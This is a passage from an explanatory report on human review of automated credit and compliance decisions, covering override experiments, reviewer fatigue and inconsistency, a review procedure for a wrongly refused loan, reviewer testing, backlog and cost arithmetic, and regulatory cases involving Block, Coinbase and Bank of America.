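The experiment is a better test of how people respond to biased advice than of whether they can find mistakes. The participants had no bank statements to check, and the loan was part of a game with a few euros at stake. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they needed clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines.

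### When human judgement improves lending

The best evidence that discretion can help comes from lending between businesses. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 trade creditors, which are suppliers that let their customers pay later. All used the Credit2B platform, whose model scored customers and recommended a credit limit for each. In December 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limits, and told them to move it if they had private information about a customer.

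Suppliers with the slider moved their lending 18% further from the recommendations than the control group did. Over the next two months, the share of credit that their customers failed to pay on time also fell by 13% more than in the control group. They did not lend more in total, but shifted credit from some customers to others.

The benefit came from private firms with no social media accounts, for which the model probably had the least information. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the others with listed companies or with private firms that had social media accounts. They did worse with customers that many suppliers were competing for, although their total sales orders rose. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, in which case some of the "bad" overrides were commercial choices. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020),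 also reports lower credit risk and higher orders.

These results don't transfer directly to consumer loans. Trade credit usually carries no interest, and two months is a short time to judge a loan. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. The control group could depart from the model somewhat, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Still, it suggests that a reviewer could contribute to the plumber's case by reading the contracts she has signed for the next six months, which contain information the model lacks. He would probably add little by looking again at the same income figure and score.

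*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, is less encouraging. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on the risky and complex ones, which a lender's cut-offs tend to send to reviewers. However, HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of credit decisions that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

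The disagreement is partly about what human reviewers should do. A reviewer may predict repayment less accurately than the model and still be the only one who can listen to a customer's explanation or notice that a document belongs to someone else. The car-lending experiment compared underwriters' decisions with an algorithm's, but did not test how well people check an algorithm's proposals. The performance gap between the underwriters and the algorithm was widest at thresholds where underwriters were likely to have a conflict of interest, so poor incentives may explain part of it.

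A recent field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, comes closer to testing a review procedure. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This supports asking reviewers to question a proposal before they accept it. But more overrides aren't always better, since the professionals in the JRC experiment would have earned more by overriding less.

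Reviewers may behave differently with newer systems. The JRC's random forests, which combine many decision trees, and Credit2B's 2018 neural network produced grades or limits. A language model can also write a fluent argument for refusing the plumber. Sharma's fraud agent wrote fluent arguments even when it was wrong. A written argument gives the reviewer claims to check against the documents, but he may also find it convincing enough to skip the check. We can't tell from results on older scoring tools which effect is stronger.

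### Tired reviewers and inconsistent reviewers

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined a review queue at a large bank. In March 2016, businesses struggling to repay their loans asked the bank to change the terms. Its software settled the 64,950 simpler requests, and most of the rest went to 30 full-time credit officers. The study covers 26,501 of those officers' decisions, an average of 46 per officer per day.

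The officers approved 40% of requests. Before 11:00, a typical application had a 36.3% chance of approval. It was 4.2 percentage points lower between 13:00 and 14:00, recovered by 15:00, and fell to 3.8 points below the morning level after 17:00. Baer and Schnall interpret this as decision fatigue, in which tired people fall back on the choice that takes least effort, here refusal.

They estimated that the officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had always decided as they did before 11:00. About 32 more loans would then have been repaid, worth $509,023 in one month. This estimate is less certain than the daily pattern because it assumes that changing a loan's terms improved the chance of repayment by as much as the records suggest. Officers may have approved firms that were stronger in ways the records didn't show. The sum is also about $16,000 per extra loan repaid, while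 the median balance was $3,570, so a few large loans probably account for much of it.

The data can't prove that fatigue caused the pattern, because the bank did not record when officers took breaks. But some other explanations look unlikely. The workflow system assigned the cases, so officers could not save the easy ones for the morning. And after allowing for recorded risk, loans decided at midday were no less likely to be repaid.

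Approval rates differed much more between officers than between hours of the day, so which officer reviewed a customer's file could matter more than the time of the review. Seventeen of the 30 officers approved loans clearly more or less often than a reference colleague of the same grade, even after Baer and Schnall allowed for the recorded risk of each loan.

A small study of computer security staff found even less consistency. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) gave three analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company the same 2,000 alerts without the model's scores.

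| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Escalated alerts that were real threats | Real threats escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| Second | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| Third | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

The three agreed no more often than they would have by chance. About half the alerts were real threats, so the second analyst would have done better by escalating alerts at random.

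This is weak evidence about finance. The study had only four analysts, and the "real threats" were alerts that the company's staff had earlier judged to be threats, without independent confirmation. The alert's category alone almost reproduced those judgements, so an analyst who used a different rule would have scored badly. Ghifiardi and Rachman also report sessions of about 45 minutes, which would leave little more than a second per alert, so the analysts were probably sorting alerts in bulk. Even so, a firm that gives each case to one reviewer would never discover a disagreement this large.

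Security researchers also lack good field evidence on fatigue. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies and found that few had tested a system in real operations. They say overloaded analysts cope by skimming for severe alerts, suppressing whole types of alert or relying too much on a tool's severity score. A loan reviewer with too many files could take similar shortcuts.

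### Green's argument that oversight can give false comfort

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines about 40 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision. That official may then take the blame for an error he had little chance of catching. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

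Managers at the invented lender might likewise accept a model that wrongly refuses many self-employed applicants, reasoning that "a person checks the difficult ones". Green raised workload again in 2025, telling the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

The first argument has good replies. Costello and colleagues show that people can improve on a model when they have information it lacks, and a bank can check many of its decisions against later repayments, which many public agencies can't do. Removing the reviewer also doesn't repair the model, and the plumber's misread income will stay wrong if nobody reads her complaint.

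Review also has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), which discusses human oversight under the EU's AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in its idea of fairness. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be needed for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

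Neither reply answers Green's second argument. Giving the plumber a hearing is worthwhile, but the lender can't count the reviewer as protection against the model's errors unless it has measured how many the reviewer catches. Until then, it is sensible to assess the model as if nobody were checking it.

### A procedure for a refused loan

Suppose the plumber contests the refusal she received because her income was misread as £3,100 instead of £31,000. The table sets out a standard operating procedure for her case. Most of its steps respond to a failure that researchers have documented, but most have not been tested in a loan queue.

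| Step | What happens | Failure it is meant to prevent | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A review starts when a customer contests a refusal, when a referred case is heading for refusal, or when a random sample selects one | Confident errors never reach a person | Sound by design: score-based rules can't select these cases |
| Evidence shown | The reviewer sees the original documents beside the figures the model used, without gender or nationality where he doesn't need them | He adds little to what the model knew, or follows his own preferences | Indirect: discretion helped where the model had little data |
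| Initial view | He records a provisional decision before he sees the model's score and reasons | Biased advice shifts his choice even when he knows about the bias | Reasonable but untested; encouraging criticism helped loan officers |
| Authority | He can approve the loan, up to a set amount, without a manager's signature | He defers to the employer's system | Partial: suppliers departed further from the model when they had a slider |
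| Reason | He records the main reason for his decision, whether or not he agrees with the model | Nobody can tell a correction from a prejudice | The JRC recommends recording reasons for overrides; the effect is untested |
| Second review | A colleague decides some cases without seeing the first decision | The result depends on who opens the file | Reasonable but untested |
| Deadline | He decides within two working days, and reviewers take fixed breaks | Tired or hurried reviewers refuse more often | Reasonable but untested |
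| Expiry default | A late case goes to a supervisor and the refusal isn't confirmed | Refusal becomes the answer whenever staff are busy | Reasonable but untested |
| Escalation | He reports a fault that could affect other customers | The lender corrects one case and leaves the rest | Reasonable but untested |

The evidence step matters most for the plumber. A reviewer who sees only "income: £3,100" has no reason to doubt it, but with her tax return beside it he can spot the missing digit in seconds. Hiding gender and nationality is less reliable, because her name and bank statements may reveal both.

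The initial view has a weakness in this queue, because a reviewer who handles only contested refusals knows what the model decided before he opens the file. The lender could mix in a few applications that the model approved, so that a case's presence in the queue no longer reveals the model's decision. The reviewer should also answer specific questions, such as what the applicant's income was in each of the last 12 months, because a vague first impression would leave more room for his own preferences.

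If this step added one minute to each of the lender's 60 referrals an hour, reviewing them would fill all seven reviewers' time and the queue would keep growing. With eight reviewers, about 15% of applicants would wait more than ten minutes, by the Erlang C formula, so the lender would need nine to meet its target of no more than 10%. It might therefore start with contested refusals and measure the benefit before extending the step.

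A reviewer's authority depends on both what the rules allow and how much work an override takes. Before the slider was introduced, some of the suppliers that Costello and colleagues studied needed senior managers' approval to depart from the recommended limit. If the plumber's reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but needs a form and a signature to approve her loan, the lender has made it easier to agree with the system than to override it. Asking him for a reason only when he overrides has the same effect, so the procedure requires a reason for either decision.

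*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving reviewers guidelines on when to override the system, as well as data on their own performance and biases. The guidelines could list four reasons for an override: the model used a wrong fact, the reviewer has relevant new information, the lender's policy allows an exception, or the reviewer weighs the same facts differently. The first two are the easiest to defend. If reviewers cite the fourth for most overrides, a manager should check whether those overrides favour particular groups of applicants.

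A second review of every case would double the work, so the lender has to choose which cases get one. A colleague could review every case in which the first reviewer favoured approval but then refused after seeing the model's score, since the score may have changed the reviewer's mind. The lender should add a random sample of other cases, including refusals that both the first reviewer and the model supported. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague can decide and tell both of them why.

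Fixed breaks cost little, and Baer and Schnall suggest brief rest periods, though their data can't show that breaks caused the afternoon recovery. The lender can choose a deadline other than two working days. Under the expiry default, the supervisor must actually decide the case, because letting late cases pile up with the supervisor would only move the backlog.

The plumber's reviewer should approve the loan if the corrected income supports it, then consider whether the same fault could have affected other applicants. A mistyped figure may be an isolated error, but if the software misread a standard tax form, it has probably misread others, and he should report it at once instead of waiting for a second complaint.

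### How to test the review

Reviewers can miss most errors even when the written procedure looks thorough. The lender can test the procedure in four ways, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

#### Planted cases

A planted case is one whose right answer the lender already knows. The lender might take an old application, remove a digit from the income figure and put the altered application in the queue. The answer should rest on a fact that anyone can check. A planted case shouldn't ask for a prediction of whether a borderline applicant will repay, because even a good reviewer can't know that about one person.

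The lender also needs planted cases in which the model was right. Otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. The planted cases must look ordinary and be no more common than real errors, or reviewers will become unusually alert. The software must prevent the planted cases from affecting real customers, payments and credit records.

If the team catches 30 of 40 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. Split among seven reviewers, the 40 errors come to fewer than six each, far too few to rank individuals. Results from a sample this small are better used to judge the team and the screen design.

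Planted cases can also measure fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in decision quality as accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy after a given time:

$$\Delta Q(t) = Q(0) - Q(t)$$

If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in the first hour and 65% in the seventh, the lender would need about 135 planted errors in each of those hours to have a good chance of detecting the decline. Collecting that many results would take many months.

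#### Blind double review

In a blind double review, two people decide the same real case and neither sees the other's answer. Simple agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who approve most applications will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two of the lender's reviewers each approve 60% of cases and agree on 80%. They would agree on 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so kappa is 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The three security analysts had an average kappa of −0.02.

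Two reviewers can also agree because they share a bias, so a high kappa doesn't prove they are right. But the lender can calculate kappa without knowing the correct answers, and a low value shows that the outcome depends heavily on which reviewer gets the case.

#### Time per case

Time records are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The bank that Baer and Schnall studied recorded only when each decision was entered, so a 30-minute gap might have been a hard case or a lunch break. Even when the lender records active review time, a two-minute review could be careless or expert. If reviewers miss more planted errors when they work quickly, they need more time.

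#### Overrides and the errors behind them

The override rate is the easiest measure to report and the easiest to misread. Suppose that three teams each review 1,000 proposals:

| | Good model, careful team | Poor model, inattentive team | Good model, overconfident team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 150 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals corrected | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Correct proposals overturned | 4 | 4 | 84 |
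| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Overrides that were right | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Model errors caught | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 138 | 88 |

The first two teams have the same override rate and the same share of correct overrides, but one leaves 8 wrong decisions and the other leaves 138. The difference is in the proposals that reviewers accepted, so a manager who looked only at overrides could not tell the teams apart.

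In a blind check of 50 of those accepted proposals, chosen at random, the lender would expect to find about seven errors by the inattentive team and probably none by the careful one. The check has to be blind because a second reviewer who knows that both the model and a colleague chose refusal may just agree with them.

The overconfident team catches as many of the model's errors as the careful one but adds 84 of its own. Without review, the lender would have had only 20 wrong decisions. Telling reviewers to "challenge the AI more" could therefore make results worse if the lender counts overrides without checking whether they were correct.

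Overrides that end in refusal are harder to check because the lender never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. It has to rely on planted cases and second reviews instead. It should also compare overrides to approval and to refusal across groups of applicants, including the self-employed.

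## What do backlogs reveal about cost and risk?

Second reviews and planted cases take up reviewers' time, and a team with little time to spare can fall behind long before its managers notice. The backlog often reveals costs that the firm didn't count when it decided to automate. In three American enforcement cases, customers or the public suffered much of the harm before a regulator fined the firm.

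### How a small shortfall accumulates

Suppose the invented lender's referrals rise to 72 an hour while its seven reviewers can still close only 70. The queue grows by two cases an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day. After 250 working days it holds 4,000 cases. If reviewers take cases in order, a new applicant then waits about 57 working hours (4,000 / 70), or just over seven working days.

The shortfall is less than 3% of referrals and easy to miss. Under the assumptions behind Erlang C, chance variation in arrivals and review times typically moves a busy queue up or down by about 34 cases a day, so a steady rise of 16 a day would take around 18 working days to stand out clearly.

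A growing backlog can breach a lender's internal target long before it breaches a legal deadline. The lender would miss its own ten-minute target by the end of the first day. If it were American, it would have 30 days to tell an applicant its decision, and the queue would need to reach about 11,500 cases before the wait alone used up that time. With the queue growing by 16 cases a day, that would take nearly three years. Until then, a monthly report that counted only breaches of the 30-day limit would not show the problem.

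Clearing the backlog also takes far longer than preventing it. Two extra reviews an hour need 12 minutes of work, but by the end of the year the 4,000 open cases need 400 hours. If the lender added an eighth reviewer then, the team would close eight more cases an hour than arrived and would take 500 working hours, or about three months, to catch up.

A real loan queue would probably stop growing earlier because some applicants would give up. Once two applicants an hour withdraw, the team can keep up with the rest and the number of open cases levels off. Money-laundering alerts stay open until someone reviews them, so a queue of them can keep growing for years.

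#### The same number of cases, but more work

A team can also fall behind when each case takes longer. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, described this problem in its response to the Mills Review. Based on a small, early sample, it estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments of complaints.

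AI can help customers who struggle with written English or with organising their evidence, and a clear submission saves the caseworker time. But some submissions were very long or incoherent, or cited laws and past decisions that don't exist, and caseworkers had to check them. Some professional representatives sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. In some types of case, heavy use of AI also made the parties less willing to compromise, so more cases went to an ombudsman for a final decision.

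The Financial Ombudsman Service gives no figure for the extra time. As a rough illustration, suppose a complaints team is 86% utilised and a tenth of its cases start taking three times as long. The team's workload rises by 20%, utilisation reaches about 103%, and the queue starts to grow even though complaint numbers have not changed. Financial firms told the ombudsman that long AI-written complaints were slowing their responses too, although they did not yet see a significant effect on their operations.

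### The full cost of an automated decision

A business case for automation usually compares the price of the software with the wages it saves. It may include some review time, but it tends to omit what happens when customers wait, when staff have to redo work, or when the system makes a mistake. One way to bring these costs together is to calculate an average for every decision, including those no person sees:

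$$C = m + \frac{F}{N} + r\,(R + D) + k\,K + e\,E + \frac{P}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of decisions a year and $r$ is the referral rate. The hypothetical lender makes 2.4 million decisions a year (1,200 an hour for 2,000 hours) and refers 5% of them. The table explains the other terms. All amounts are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Term | What it covers | Assumption | Pence per decision |
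|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Running the model | 2p a decision | 2.0 |
| $F/N$ | Maintaining, monitoring and testing the system | $F$ is £240,000 a year | 10.0 |
| $rR$ | Review labour, including breaks, idle time and repeat reviews | The team costs £250 an hour and handles 60 referrals, so $R$ is £4.17 | 20.8 |
| $rD$ | Lost business, or other losses, while cases wait | 2% of referred applicants give up, at an average cost of £50 each, so $D$ is £1 | 5.0 |
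| $kK$ | Handling complaints | 1 decision in 500 leads to a complaint that costs £60 | 12.0 |
| $eE$ | Losses and redress from wrong decisions | 1 decision in 1,000 costs £150 | 15.0 |
| $P/N$ | Penalties and large clean-up projects | A 1% chance each year of a £5 million bill, so $P$ is £50,000 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | | | **66.9** |

The software itself accounts for only 2p of the 67p. Review labour is the largest item and is easy to underestimate. If a reviewer costs £25 an hour, a six-minute review costs £2.50 in wages. But the lender needs ten people on the payroll to keep seven at work, so the team costs £250 an hour, or £4.17 for each of the 60 referrals. A business case that included only the software, its upkeep and six minutes of wages per referral would show a cost of 24.5p, a little over a third of the full amount.

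The formula can also show whether another reviewer is worth paying for. With 72 referrals an hour and seven reviewers, the queue stops growing only when two applicants an hour give up. That comes to 4,000 lost applicants a year, at a cost of £200,000. Keeping an eighth reviewer on duty would cost about £71,000, including cover for breaks and absences.

Some of these terms are much harder to estimate than others. The lender can read its wage bill from its accounts, but it can learn the error rate $e$ only by testing the system's decisions. The penalty term is misleading because 2p a decision looks trivial, but the £5 million bill, if it comes, would be due all at once. The lender also can't treat a legal deadline as optional just because the expected fine is small.

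The formula, like a ranking based only on the lender's own losses, leaves out the plumber's losses from a delay. The gap is larger for money-laundering alerts, because a late review mostly harms the public and the bank might set $D$ close to zero. The bank then has little financial reason to hire more reviewers unless it takes the chance of a penalty seriously.

#### The 70 to 75% estimate

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a banking service agent's variable running costs. Citing this estimate in The Business Times, Wei You Pan says McKinsey "found" it, which makes it sound firmer than it is. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, bases the article on its own analysis and work with clients, and gives no sample size or method for the estimate.

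The estimate leaves out the cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, which McKinsey treats as fixed costs. Another McKinsey example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A conversational agent that brings in 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and one that brings in twice as many costs $15,000 to $20,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, variable costs are about 40% of the total at the lower volume and 57% at the higher one. If oversight made up the same share of variable costs here as in the estimate, it would account for roughly 30 to 40% of the total.

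Review labour's share of costs also depends on the technology. The invented lender's conventional model costs 2p to run, so review labour makes up about 91% of the combined variable cost of the model and review. The share is high because the model is cheap to run, so it doesn't show that the lender has too many reviewers.

McKinsey gives a more useful figure for planning. It would expect risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs in bank customer onboarding. If the invented lender referred that share of applications, 120 to 240 would reach the queue every hour. The lender would need more than 12 reviewers on duty at the lower rate and more than 24 at the higher one. Automation might still save money. In McKinsey's illustrative example, opening an account takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of people providing oversight, yet the full cost per customer falls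 from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

Firms seem to underestimate what AI costs to run. In McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?*, 93% of survey respondents reported exceeding their AI budgets, though that figure doesn't separate review costs from computing costs. EY's *Unlocking agentic value* points out that the model supplier's invoice may not include the cost of evaluating agents, updating their knowledge bases and designing how people work with them. EY sells advice on such projects, but a firm can easily check the point against its own accounts.

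McKinsey suggests cutting oversight costs by redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person. A lender could do that by fixing software that misreads tax forms. It could also widen the range of scores at which the model decides without human review, which would save the same review time but let more errors through.

### Three backlogs that led to penalties

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) and two federal regulators have described in unusual detail how large review queues failed. They did not attribute any of these failures to AI, but their findings are still relevant because AI systems can also generate cases faster than people can review them, or replace human review.

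#### Block: new customers and new tools

Block owns Cash App, which people use to send money and trade Bitcoin. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* of April 2025, Block's backlog of money-laundering alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. If the growth took two years, the backlog grew by an average of about 300 alerts per working day.

NYDFS says the backlog arose partly because Block failed to predict how many alerts its growing customer base would produce and how many staff it would need, and partly because it introduced new monitoring tools that generated more alerts. Tools that detect more suspicious payments are of limited use if the extra alerts wait for months.

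Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to report the customer. Between February 2021 and September 2022, investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, and Block filed suspicious activity reports an average of 129 days after it. Block filed some reports more than a year after the alert. Faster investigators could not have solved this, because the average case had already missed the deadline before work on it began.

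Meanwhile, the suspicious activity could continue. Block paid a $40 million penalty and had to accept an independent monitor for at least 12 months. The monitor's tasks included checking whether Block's plans would prevent another backlog. The penalty also covers weak identity checks and other failings, so the backlog's share is unknown. NYDFS credits Block with spending heavily to clear the backlog and hiring more compliance staff. NYDFS doesn't mention AI or explain how the new monitoring tools worked.

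#### Coinbase: alerts that reviewers had to check twice

Customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency trading platform, made 25 times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) attributes much of this backlog to a failure to predict or manage the growing number of alerts and to a lack of compliance staff.

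Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the queue, and in April 2022 it told NYDFS it had resolved the backlog. But its own quality checks had found serious problems by March. Its training did not scale to so many people, and it did not properly track who attended. Some contractor firms failed to check their staff's work to Coinbase's standard, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks.

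In May, Coinbase asked an audit firm to examine the work of three contractors that had cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts failed the quality check. For one contractor, 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of a single kind failed, and for another, 73% failed, also for a single kind of alert. Coinbase decided to review again all of the roughly 52,000 alerts these two had cleared. It did not tell NYDFS about the problems until July.

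NYDFS calls a substantial portion of the contractors' reviews "rife with errors". The extreme failure rates apply only to particular kinds of alert, and a contractor could fail a quality check despite reaching the right conclusion, since the file might only have lacked an explanation. In the backlog, NYDFS found possible money laundering, suspected activity related to child sexual abuse material, and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase had not dealt with at the time.

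Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend at least another $50 million on compliance over two years. These sums, too, cover several other failings. NYDFS describes monitoring software that raises an alert when a transaction crosses a threshold, and does not mention AI in its findings. The case matters for the cost formula because a firm that hurries to clear an alert can end up paying for the same review twice.

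#### Bank of America: a filter in place of investigations

During the pandemic, Bank of America supplied prepaid debit cards for unemployment benefits in 12 US states. In the summer of 2020, the number of cardholders reporting unauthorised transactions surged. Until then, the bank's investigators might compare the location of a transaction with the customer's habits, check cash-machine footage or phone the customer.

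According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank replaced this work on 28 September 2020 with an automated "Fraud Filter" that used three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and, during most of the following months, also froze the customer's account. An internal presentation that September acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, but called this "unmanageable" given the volume.

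The bank had good reason to suspect fraud. CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* describes a significant number of criminals who had obtained benefits and then made false claims to get more money. But identity thieves had also attacked legitimate accounts, and the filter could not reliably tell false claims from real ones. By June 2021 it had rejected about 188,000 claims from people who, according to the CFPB, were wrongly refused. The bank also ran the filter on old cases and took back the money from more than 11,000 claims it had already investigated and paid.

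Many customers then had to join another queue. Until March 2021, the bank generally required Californians with frozen accounts to prove their identity to the state's employment agency. In July 2020 that agency had about 1,400 staff and received an average of 6.7 million calls a week, nearly 4,800 per employee. In August it answered and resolved 1% of incoming calls. The bank was in regular contact with the agency all summer but did not warn it about the filter. Customers could avoid the agency only if a complaint made through a politician, lawyer, legal aid group or journalist reached the bank's executives.

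From May to July 2020, customers also waited an average of nearly two hours to speak to the only department that could take a claim. Any count of open claims left out callers who gave up, so it understated how many people needed help.

People lost access to their benefits for weeks or months, and some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed. CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022) puts the financial harm at hundreds of millions of dollars, which the bank had to redress. The bank also paid the CFPB a $100 million penalty, and the OCC (2022) fined it $125 million. It settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

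The two penalties together come to almost $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims, enough to pay for many hours of investigation. The comparison is incomplete because the penalties also cover other violations, and the bank would have had to investigate the claims that the filter correctly rejected too. Still, the bank saved on review labour but ended up paying redress and penalties.

The CFPB describes the filter as an automated process and doesn't call it AI. The filter used only three indicators, so it may have been a simple set of rules. A sophisticated model would have caused the same legal problem if the bank had treated its output as the whole investigation. The CFPB barred the bank from rejecting these cardholders' claims or freezing their accounts solely because of an automated filter, and required the bank to assess the risks of future surges in volume.

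### How a queue can shrink while risk grows

The number of open cases fell quickly at Coinbase, and Bank of America's filter could settle a claim without an investigator. A manager who looked only at queue length would have counted both as successes. The table shows six ways queue length can be misleading and how a firm can detect each one.

| What changes | Why the queue gets shorter | What to measure |
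|---|---|---|
| The firm raises the threshold for an alert | Fewer cases enter | Alerts per 1,000 transactions, and the share of suspicious cases in a random sample just below the threshold |
| Staff or software close old cases in bulk | Cases leave without a real review | Closures with the same time stamp or reason, and errors in a sample of them |
| Reviewers hurry | Each case takes less time | Active minutes per case, failed quality checks and reopened cases |
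| Staff move cases to another queue | Another team or organisation now holds them | Total time since the first alert or request, across all queues |
| Cases expire | The expiry default decides them | Expiries as a share of the cases that fell due |
| Customers can't get through | Cases never enter | Phone waits, abandoned calls and unfinished online forms |

Block's monitoring shows how thresholds can hide risk, although NYDFS doesn't connect them with the backlog. Using data from one supplier, Block's system raised an alert on a Bitcoin payment only when the recipient's digital wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked the payment automatically only when the exposure passed 10%. NYDFS objected that any transfer to such wallets is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to justify the thresholds. Payments to wallets with less than 1% exposure raised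 no alerts for reviewers, so nobody could have spotted the problem by looking at the queue.

Some reductions are genuine. Block once filed a single report on 91 people who held 16,811 accounts. An analyst who sees linked accounts together can avoid repeating the same investigation thousands of times. A better model may also produce fewer false positives, and the firm can check whether it does by sampling the cases that no longer reach reviewers.

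#### A check that needs four numbers

A firm can often tell whether a backlog fell through proper reviews by comparing the number of cases that left the queue with the time reviewers had. Suppose the invented lender starts a month of 160 working hours with 4,000 open cases and receives 72 an hour, or 11,520 in total. It ends the month with 1,000. The number that left is

$$4{,}000 + 11{,}520 - 1{,}000 = 14{,}520$$

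At six minutes a case, seven reviewers can close only 11,200 cases in that time. Either the other 3,320 left the queue without a full review, or the average review fell to about 4.6 minutes. The cause may be innocent, such as 3,000 duplicate records or uncounted unpaid overtime, but a manager told of a 75% fall in the backlog should ask for the explanation before treating it as an improvement.

The lender should record why each case left the queue: a reviewer decided it, the deadline passed, the applicant withdrew, staff closed it in bulk or another team took it. It should also keep the original arrival time when a case moves or reopens. Otherwise a case that has been with three teams for 20 days each will look 20 days old.

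#### Old cases and reopened cases

The average age of open cases can fall while a queue gets worse. Suppose 900 cases are one day old and 100 are 90 days old, for an average of 9.9 days. The next day, 1,000 new cases arrive and reviewers close none. The queue has doubled, but the average age has fallen to about 5.5 days because half the cases are new.

A backlog report is more useful when it gives the number of cases past their deadline and the age that the oldest 5% exceed. The age of the oldest case also helps, though one file that a court has told the bank to leave open could make the whole queue look slower than it is. These measures matter especially when a firm ranks cases by value per minute of review time, because the average wait can stay short while the lowest-ranked files go unread.

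The average time to close a case has a similar weakness because it leaves out cases that are still open. Block's 129-day average, for example, covers reports it had filed, so it can't include alerts that were still waiting. A firm should publish the age of its open cases alongside the time it took to close the others.

A rise in reopened cases can be a sign of hurried reviews, but a low rate is weak evidence of good reviews if cases are reopened only when customers ask. Until at least December 2021, if Bank of America paid a claim and then reversed the payment, it corrected the claim only when the customer asked for reconsideration. If a customer gave up after hours on the phone, the case would have been counted as closed and never reopened. A lender also needs its own random checks, and should compare the error rate before and after any effort to clear a backlog.

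The lender also has to decide in advance what it will do when these figures get worse. For example, if more cases arrive than leave for five days running, it might move trained staff from less urgent work. If the oldest 5% of cases are still getting older a week later, it could hire temporary reviewers, starting with a small group and checking their decisions before adding more. Raising the referral threshold should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for the length of the queue, because the manager who is responsible gains from the change whether or not customers do.

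## What happens when the system fails or is withdrawn?

A model that stops working can create a backlog of a thousand cases in an hour, while steady understaffing takes months to build one that size. A lender should prepare for three kinds of failure: the system goes down, it keeps running but makes wrong decisions, or its supplier changes or withdraws it. Wrong decisions are much harder to notice than downtime because the queue keeps moving at its usual speed.

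### Spotting wrong decisions and knowing when to stop

A refusal based on a misread income looks like any other refusal in the lender's records. The applicant may not complain, and a loan approved by mistake can take months to default. Reviewers won't see most of these errors if the model makes them with high confidence.

Suppose a software update makes the invented lender's system misread every statement from one high-street bank. That bank's customers send in 60 applications an hour, and the model now refuses all of them, compared with 30% of applications before. Total refusals rise from 360 an hour to about 402. Chance alone typically moves the hourly total by about 16, so a manager who watches only the total might need two hours to be fairly sure that something is wrong. If the lender counts refusals separately for each bank, it would see ten in a row from this one within about ten minutes.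 The probability of that happening by chance is about 6 in a million. (A lender that watches hundreds of groups at once needs a strict threshold like this, or it will get frequent false alarms.)

The lender can also run a fixed set of old applications through the system every few minutes. If a score changes and nobody meant to change anything, the software or a supplier's model has changed. This check can't detect a new type of fraud or a recession, because the old applications don't reflect changes in customers.

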